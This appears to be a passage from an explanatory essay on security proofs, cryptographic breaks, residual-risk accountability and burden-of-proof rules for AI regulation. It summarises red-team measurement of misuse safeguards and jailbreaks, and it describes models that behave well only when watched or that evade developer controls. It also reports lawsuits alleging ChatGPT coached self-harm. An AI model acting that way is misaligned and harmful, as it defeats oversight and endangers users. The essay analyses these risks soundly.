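With a billion signatures and a δ of 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>, the chance of a forgery is at most 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. But if a mathematician finds a method that solves the problem with probability 1 in a billion, the bound rises to 1, which rules out nothing. The proof is still valid, but its premise no longer holds. Cryptographers have no proof that the problems behind today's public-key encryption are hard. They rely on these problems because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them quickly.

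Proofs about software have a similar weakness. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart). In 2013, researchers proved that seL4 prevents information from flowing between programs in violation of a stated policy. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took 200,000 lines.

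A few years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a weakness in processors that can reveal secret data through differences in timing. The seL4 proof used a model of the machine that left out timing, so the theorem remained true even though a real computer could leak secrets. The seL4 researchers had been open about this. Still, a customer who heard that the kernel was "proved secure" would probably have expected it to keep secrets on an ordinary chip.

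Böhme argues that people often recognize a necessary property only after its absence has caused trouble. In 2018, Google gave Android a tool for cropping pictures, and five years later researchers found that it left the cropped-out part in the file. Anyone who had cropped a card number out of a picture before sharing it might have shared the number anyway. It seems obvious now that cropping should delete the unwanted part from the file, but that requirement was missing.

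Computers can check every step of a proof, but they can't tell whether it proves the right thing. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), adding that checking the theorem's wording often takes human experts. Böhme recommends treating each new flaw as a counterexample. Engineers would repair both the software and the method that missed the flaw, then look for the next one, so the claim would improve over time but never be final.

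### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Discoveries announced in December 2026 challenged the assumption that certain problems are hard. On December 2, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the affected systems were no stronger before the discovery, although people had more reason to trust them then.

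Neither announcement names an algorithm, and the two companies are withholding their methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the government's guidance that ordinary computers may be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves. Security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was "broken", and noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people.

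Cryptographers can call a scheme broken once an attack beats the claimed bound, even if the attack is impractical. Suppose the best attack was expected to take 2<sup>128</sup> steps and turns out to take 2<sup>100</sup>. A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to run it. Such a break would be consistent with the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. But outsiders can't check whether the real weaknesses are of this kind, so they have to take the assurance on trust.

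Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The designers of post-quantum cryptography chose mathematical problems that should stay hard even for quantum computers, but confidence in those problems also comes from failed attempts to solve them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. The companies report that the new weaknesses don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography.

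Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at this, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. Problems that survive would deserve more confidence than they do today. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also concludes that organizations should be able to replace an algorithm quickly instead of relying on any one. That doesn't make a break less likely, but it gives attackers less time to use it. It can't protect messages that attackers recorded earlier and decrypt after the break.

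### Who answers for the remaining risk

Under the Common Criteria, the owners of the assets a system protects decide whether to run it with residual vulnerabilities, and they should be able to defend their decision.

Before a US government agency puts an information system into use, a named senior official must sign an authorization to operate, explicitly accepting the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the country. Assessors first test the safeguards and report the weaknesses, and the people who run the system submit a plan for fixing them. The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. Staff can prepare the documents, but only a government official, not a contractor, can accept the risk.

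Requiring an official to sign for a system's risk makes it clear whom to blame, but it protects people only if systems without a signature stay off. In 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, found 11 of its systems running without a valid authorization and recommended that the office consider shutting them down, but it kept them running. The next year, the office disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A missing authorization doesn't itself let intruders in, but it meant that the office could keep a system running without anyone having to review the risk and accept it.

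From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most hardware and software that connects to a device or network to release their products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A product with a hundred undiscovered flaws could meet this requirement, even though it sounds like an absence-of-harm claim. The requirement might also discourage makers from looking for flaws. The act therefore also requires regular security tests, a level of security appropriate to the risks, and fixes for flaws found during the product's support period.

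The act's reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide more information within 72. It must file a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their models' break-ins voluntarily this summer.

The act leaves out medical devices, for which the EU has separate rules. In the US, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to meet cybersecurity requirements since March 2023, whichever of the FDA's main routes to market they take. They must maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are cybersecure. They must also submit a plan for handling flaws found after sale and a list of the device's software components. If a flaw turns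 up in a common component, these lists show which devices, such as infusion pumps, contain it.

The phrase "reasonable assurance" comes from the general rule on device safety, but the calculation behind it is harder to apply to cybersecurity. The keypad error in the pump example affected one patient in 10,000, more or less at random. An attacker could choose the moment and affect every vulnerable pump in a hospital at once, so a low average failure rate would be little reassurance.

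### Outsiders as refuters

All of these arrangements work better if someone who will report a flaw finds it before an attacker does. A maker can hire penetration testers or offer a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw later, often after 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could avoid public refutation of its security claims by ignoring the report.

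A successful attack refutes a claim of security, but as Herley pointed out, a failed one can't prove it. Testing can still give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams test the filter independently. The first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If all flaws are equally easy to find, it probably found about half of the total too, so there are about 30 flaws. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. But some flaws are easier to find than others, and both teams will tend to find those, so more than five probably remain.

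Web browsers can still have exploitable flaws after years of such testing. Böhme recounts that one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated successful attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at a hacking contest in 2024. About 3.5 billion people use Chrome, and Google has a long-running bounty program and a highly regarded team that looks for flaws. The browser makers fixed the flaws Paul used, but until then any claim that these browsers could withstand a skilled individual was false.

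Flaws can also stay secret for a long time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 previously undisclosed flaws and the tools for exploiting them. The tools remained usable for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. Those figures predate AI models that search for flaws, and such models probably make rediscovery faster now for both defenders and attackers.

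Another problem with bounties is that other buyers may pay more. If a maker offers $20,000 for a flaw that would fetch $1 million elsewhere, an unclaimed reward is weak evidence that no such flaw exists, because anyone who found one might have sold it for more.

### From attacker effort to expected harm

AI developers also use outsiders to attack their safeguards, but a result like "our testers needed 40 hours" doesn't measure the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use such results to estimate it. In the paper's example, a hypothetical AI assistant would give meaningful help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the expected harm the assistant adds stays below a threshold *T*. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

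Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. The developer then pays a red team to try to get around the assistant's safeguards and have it fulfill the requests. The developer records how many requests each tester gets through and how long it takes. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the measurements, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds the delay a real ban would have caused, which a second team measures separately.

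The next step needs two more estimates, both partly from expert judgment. One is how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, and the other is how much time novices are willing to spend. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and the safeguards cost each of them nine months. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Time a novice will spend | Novices per year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the assistant, no safeguards | With the assistant and safeguards |
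|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 3 months | 15 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 12 months | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | | 0.5 | 73 | 5 |

The safeguards use up all the time that the first two groups are willing to spend. The most patient novices have three months left, so they do as well as novices who spend three months without safeguards. The assistant adds 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 expected deaths a year, so the developer can release it if *T* is 10.

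Attackers keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing them. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, which get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and watches social media and black markets for new ones. If somebody published a jailbreak that made the safeguards useless, the added harm would rise from 4.5 to 72.5 expected deaths a year, or about six a month. The developer therefore has to forecast the risk a month ahead and act before it crosses the threshold, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The one-month period is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a repair takes.

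This goes a step further than a Common Criteria evaluation because it ends with an amount of harm instead of a category of attacker. It also states many of its assumptions as separate claims that critics can challenge. One is that the testers are at least as capable as the novices they represent. Another is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is hard to show if the model can distinguish between them.

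The numbers about people are probably the weakest. If ten novices a year, instead of five, were willing to spend twelve months, the added harm would double to nine expected deaths, and testing the safeguards would not reveal the increase. The case also has to establish that the assistant can't contribute to the harm in any other way, such as by helping an expert. Otherwise, a good result for novices would provide little evidence about the total risk.

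The estimate subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, so it is also a marginal-risk claim. It would be close to zero if a rival had already released an equally capable model with no safeguards. To bound the total risk, the developer would also have to compare it with *T*.

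## Who should have to prove what about AI

Somebody has to choose a threshold like *T*, decide whether a developer's estimate stays below it, and bear the loss if the estimate is wrong. These may be different people, so saying that the developer "has the burden of proof" isn't enough. A complete rule must specify who supplies the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it, what happens when it is inconclusive, and who bears the loss if the judgment is wrong.

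| Product | Who supplies evidence | How strong it must be | Who judges | If it is inconclusive | Who pays for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and high-risk medical devices | The maker | Normally clinical trials showing that benefits outweigh risks | The FDA | The product stays off the market | Patients, then makers, though approval blocks many lawsuits over devices |
| 510(k) devices | The maker | Enough to show substantial equivalence to an older device | The FDA | No clearance, but the maker can try another route | Patients, then makers, whom patients can usually sue |
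| Certified security products | The vendor, plus the evaluators' own tests | Depends on the assurance level the vendor chose | A laboratory and a certification body | No certificate, but the vendor can usually still sell the product | Mostly the buyer |
| Ordinary software | Usually nobody before sale; afterward, whoever sues | Nothing before sale; in a civil court, "more likely than not" | Customers, then courts | The product stays on sale | Mostly the user, because licenses limit the vendor's liability |
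| Frontier AI in 2026 | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer's own standard | Mostly the developer, with some outside review | The release usually goes ahead | The victims, unless a court holds the developer liable |

Frontier AI developers publish long risk reports, much as pacemaker manufacturers document the safety of their devices. But if a report leaves readers unsure about the risk, developers usually release the model anyway, as they would a word processor. This default matters a great deal because the evidence about catastrophic risk is nearly always inconclusive.

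In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design was unsafe. Patients therefore have the weakest remedy for the devices that the FDA reviews most strictly. Lawmakers who copy the FDA's model for AI would have to decide whether approval should also block such claims against AI developers.

### A rule for how much risk to accept

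The simplest decision rule weighs expected harm against benefit. Suppose a project brings a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. On average it is worth *B* − *pL*, so it makes sense to proceed if

*p* × *L* < *B*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the tolerable probability, *B*/*L*.

The office agent described earlier only files documents, on a system with nightly backups. If it saves the firm $2,000 a day and a day of bad filing costs $10,000 to undo, the firm should tolerate bad days up to one time in five. After a 14-day trial without a bad day, the firm can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in five. The trial costs little even if it goes badly, so the firm can simply start, and a partner who objects should have to show that bad days are more common than that.

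Suppose that releasing a new AI model would bring society $100 billion in benefits over the next year but might kill all eight billion people. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, so the highest tolerable probability is 1 in 800,000. To establish from experience alone that the risk is below that limit, developers would need about 2.4 million such releases without a catastrophe. Nobody can run that trial, and a critic's failure to prove danger is hardly reassuring when the limit is so low. The developer has to supply some other good reason to believe the risk is below the limit.

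So the same rule puts the burden of proof on the objector in one case and on the developer in the other, depending on how the tolerable probability compares with the risk people have reason to fear before anyone offers new evidence.

The benefit can also be large. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If the model also saved a million lives by bringing cures forward, the benefit would be about $10 trillion and the tolerable probability about 1 in 8,000. That limit is a hundred times more permissive, but still far stricter than any test can confirm.

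The rule fails if nobody knows the risk, *p*. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 10, the rule gives opposite answers, and the decision again depends on which expert has to convince the other.

It also assumes that the same party receives the benefit and bears the loss. Suppose the developer would earn $10 billion from the model and could lose at most its own value, $1 trillion. The tolerable probability for its owners is then 1 in 100, 8,000 times the figure for society. Lawsuits can't close that gap, because no company could pay $80 quadrillion and nobody would be left to sue it.

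### Requiring developers to show low risk

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that the burden of proof should fall on developers. A regulator would list the categories of risk and set a limit for each. A company would have to show that the risks stay below those limits before it develops or deploys a high-risk system. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for loss of control over AI, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

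These limits would need a stated period and scope to be usable. If each new model is allowed a 1 in 100,000 risk of loss of control and the industry releases 20 models a year, the yearly risk could reach 1 in 5,000.

The argument for this approach is strongest where nobody understands the system well. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger. Its seals had eroded on earlier flights without leading to disaster, which Feynman wrote was "no guarantee that it will not the next time". A clean record could be similarly weak evidence of safety for an AI model whose developer can't explain its behavior.

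Because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, some researchers want evidence about how it works inside and how its developer trained it, as well as how it behaves. In one proposed test, a developer receives perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. The developer has to identify these by examining the models' internals, using only inputs on which all the models behave identically. A developer that passed would have some reason to trust its tools on a real model that recognizes tests, although deception that arose by itself might look different from deception that researchers had trained.

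In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no case in which reverse-engineering models' internals had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. A regulator who demanded such evidence then could have halted frontier development. Supporters of such a requirement can reply that it should work this way, since an airline can't fly a plane it hasn't shown to be airworthy, however difficult that is to show.

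In *Taking control*, written for the UK's 2023 AI summit, Miotti argued that companies' own policies presume AI is safe until auditors show that it is dangerous. That is too sweeping a description of the policies that followed, since Anthropic's old policy put the burden of proof on the company when a model came near a threshold. But Anthropic wrote that rule, judged its own compliance, and later replaced the rule, which supports Miotti's other complaint that nobody could enforce such policies.

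The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets a higher standard. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead.

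This proposal requires both broad scientific consensus and public support, so convincing one regulator, or even every scientist, isn't enough. Requiring public support responds to the objection that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Requiring consensus guards against a single agency making a mistake or giving in to pressure. But the proposal doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus "broad", and scientists might struggle to agree about a kind of system that nobody is allowed to build. Research on weaker systems could settle some of their disagreements, though perhaps not whether the results apply to stronger ones.

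In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. The objection has some force against any ban of this kind, because a government can't enforce one without knowing who is training large models. The power to find that out carries its own risks, and the simple rule leaves them out unless somebody counts them among the downsides of waiting.

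### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants binding rules but opposes a ban or a pause. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development at the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

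The decision rule helps show why a short wait is attractive. If a model is worth $100 billion a year, waiting 90 days costs about $25 billion. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than about 1 in 3.2 million. If the delay also leads to a quarter of a million deaths, it is still worthwhile if it lowers that chance by 1 in 32,000. But the delay has to reduce the risk somehow, and a law would also have to settle what happens if investigators are still unsure after 90 days.

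Anthropic's own draft bill would leave much of the burden of proof on the government when it wants to block a model. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers would have to submit to independent evaluation, but an inconclusive result would apparently not stop a release. Requiring the risk to be imminent makes blocking a model harder still, since one that might enable an attack in two years could fall outside the standard.

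Amodei would hold companies liable more often than the law on approved medical devices does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's position that following AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Companies would pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A victim would therefore still have to show fault, and a careful developer might owe nothing for a harm nobody could have foreseen. Victims would mostly bear the losses from unlisted harms themselves.

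Wasil and colleagues report that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 percent. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the rule would justify taking a 10 percent chance only for a benefit of at least $8 quadrillion, roughly 70 times the world's yearly economic output. Amodei answers that careful companies and governments can make the probability very small. He can also argue that most of the risk would remain if Anthropic stopped. Both replies may be right, but they are claims about risk that someone other than Anthropic should be able to check.

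Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development immediately and then try to negotiate an international deal. If they are right about the time needed, 90 days would mostly be a chance to notice that more time is necessary.

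### Requiring the state to show danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. More broadly, he thinks frontier companies can slow down if they want to, without involving anyone else. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position in September, when he opposed a moratorium, warned about competition from China and called safety the companies' responsibility (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

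One can hold this position without believing that AI is harmless. Most new products are neither proved safe nor obviously dangerous, so whoever judges the proof gains power over nearly all of them. A developer can never show that it has listed every harm, so a hostile regulator could always demand more proof. People also notice an accident the state failed to prevent far more readily than a cure it delayed.

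Complying with rules also takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04 percent of it, while a startup with $40 million spends half. Anthropic's draft bill would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This is a good objection to a fixed threshold. If computing costs halve every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $5 million in six years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. Congress could address this by raising the threshold over time.

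The charge of capture is harder to assess. The draft would restrict the government's power to block models, override some state laws and let companies pay their evaluators, all of which would suit a large developer. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares Sacks's worry about who writes the rules, supporting regulation but warning against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company seeking protection would probably ask for immunity in exchange for compliance, which Anthropic (2026) rejected in its June policy framework. A company's motives are a reason to examine its bill closely, but they have no bearing on how dangerous its models are.

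The decision rule favors Sacks's side for most software, because the harm is limited and the seller can fix the product. It favors that side much less for catastrophes. The clearest proof of danger would be the catastrophe itself, and the evidence that might reveal the danger earlier is mostly on the developer's computers. Even a government that accepts the burden of showing danger therefore needs the power to inspect that evidence.

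### What governments could demand in 2026

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the result a de facto licensing system.

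The administration is right in the narrow sense that no law requires a developer to obtain a license. But a company that has watched the government pull a rival's models may still feel that it needs permission. An applicant for FDA device approval knows what it has to show. In early November, however, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't tell how much evidence was enough or what happened if it fell short.

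The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and a developer that disagrees has to show why. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Still, the presumption concerns which duties apply, not whether the model is safe. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so a model can reach the market even if the evidence is inconclusive, and the Commission then has to justify removing it.

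### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments and the public increasingly depend on outside evaluators to tell them what a developer knows. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with four organizations, though it can also ask them to delay publication.

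Comparing embedded AI evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' authority. A bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank can't remove the examiner over a report it dislikes. An embedded evaluator is there because the company agreed to it, and can't stop a release.

Evaluators can also depend on developers for access to their models. METR discloses that AI companies have given it access and tokens for using their models. An evaluator couldn't do much of its work without access, so it has a reason to be tactful even if it takes no fees. Even so, METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, most clearly in its May review of the company's section on automated research. That criticism is better evidence of independence than a conflict-of-interest policy, but it concerns only one evaluator and one developer.

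Who chooses the evaluator also matters. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If five are available and each independently has a 30 percent chance of missing a particular flaw, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one would miss it. A developer that could guess which one could hire that evaluator and have a good chance of getting a clean report. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

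The label given to an evaluator's work can also overstate what the evaluator did. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them had been informal pilots. METR's access is far better now, but readers who see that an evaluator has reviewed a model still need to know whether the evaluator tested the model or only read the developer's report.

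### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Courts usually consider the question of proof after people have been hurt. On October 14, 2026, eight US states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would continue to improve them.

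Arkansas has to prove that OpenAI misled people, but it also wants to shift part of the burden of proof to the company. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state has asked the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. The state also wants to bar models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. If the court agreed, inconclusive evidence would keep those projects stopped, as it keeps a new pacemaker off the market. A state judge would then be using a law about deceptive advertising to impose something close to affirmative safety, with no regulator to set the limit.

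Arkansas is also seeking $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 100,000 users as one violation each, OpenAI would owe $1 billion. A penalty that large would give developers a strong reason to be careful about what they promise, but a weaker reason to reduce risks they never made promises about.

What the states must prove may depend largely on what OpenAI's customers took "safe" to mean. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI concedes that "no system can be perfect", which fits a bounded-risk claim. If customers understood the claim that way, a few terrible conversations among hundreds of millions of users wouldn't show that it was false. The states would need evidence of how often such conversations happen, and OpenAI holds most of that evidence. But if a parent reasonably understood "safe" to mean that the chatbot would never coach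 a child toward suicide, one proven case could be enough to show that the claim was false.
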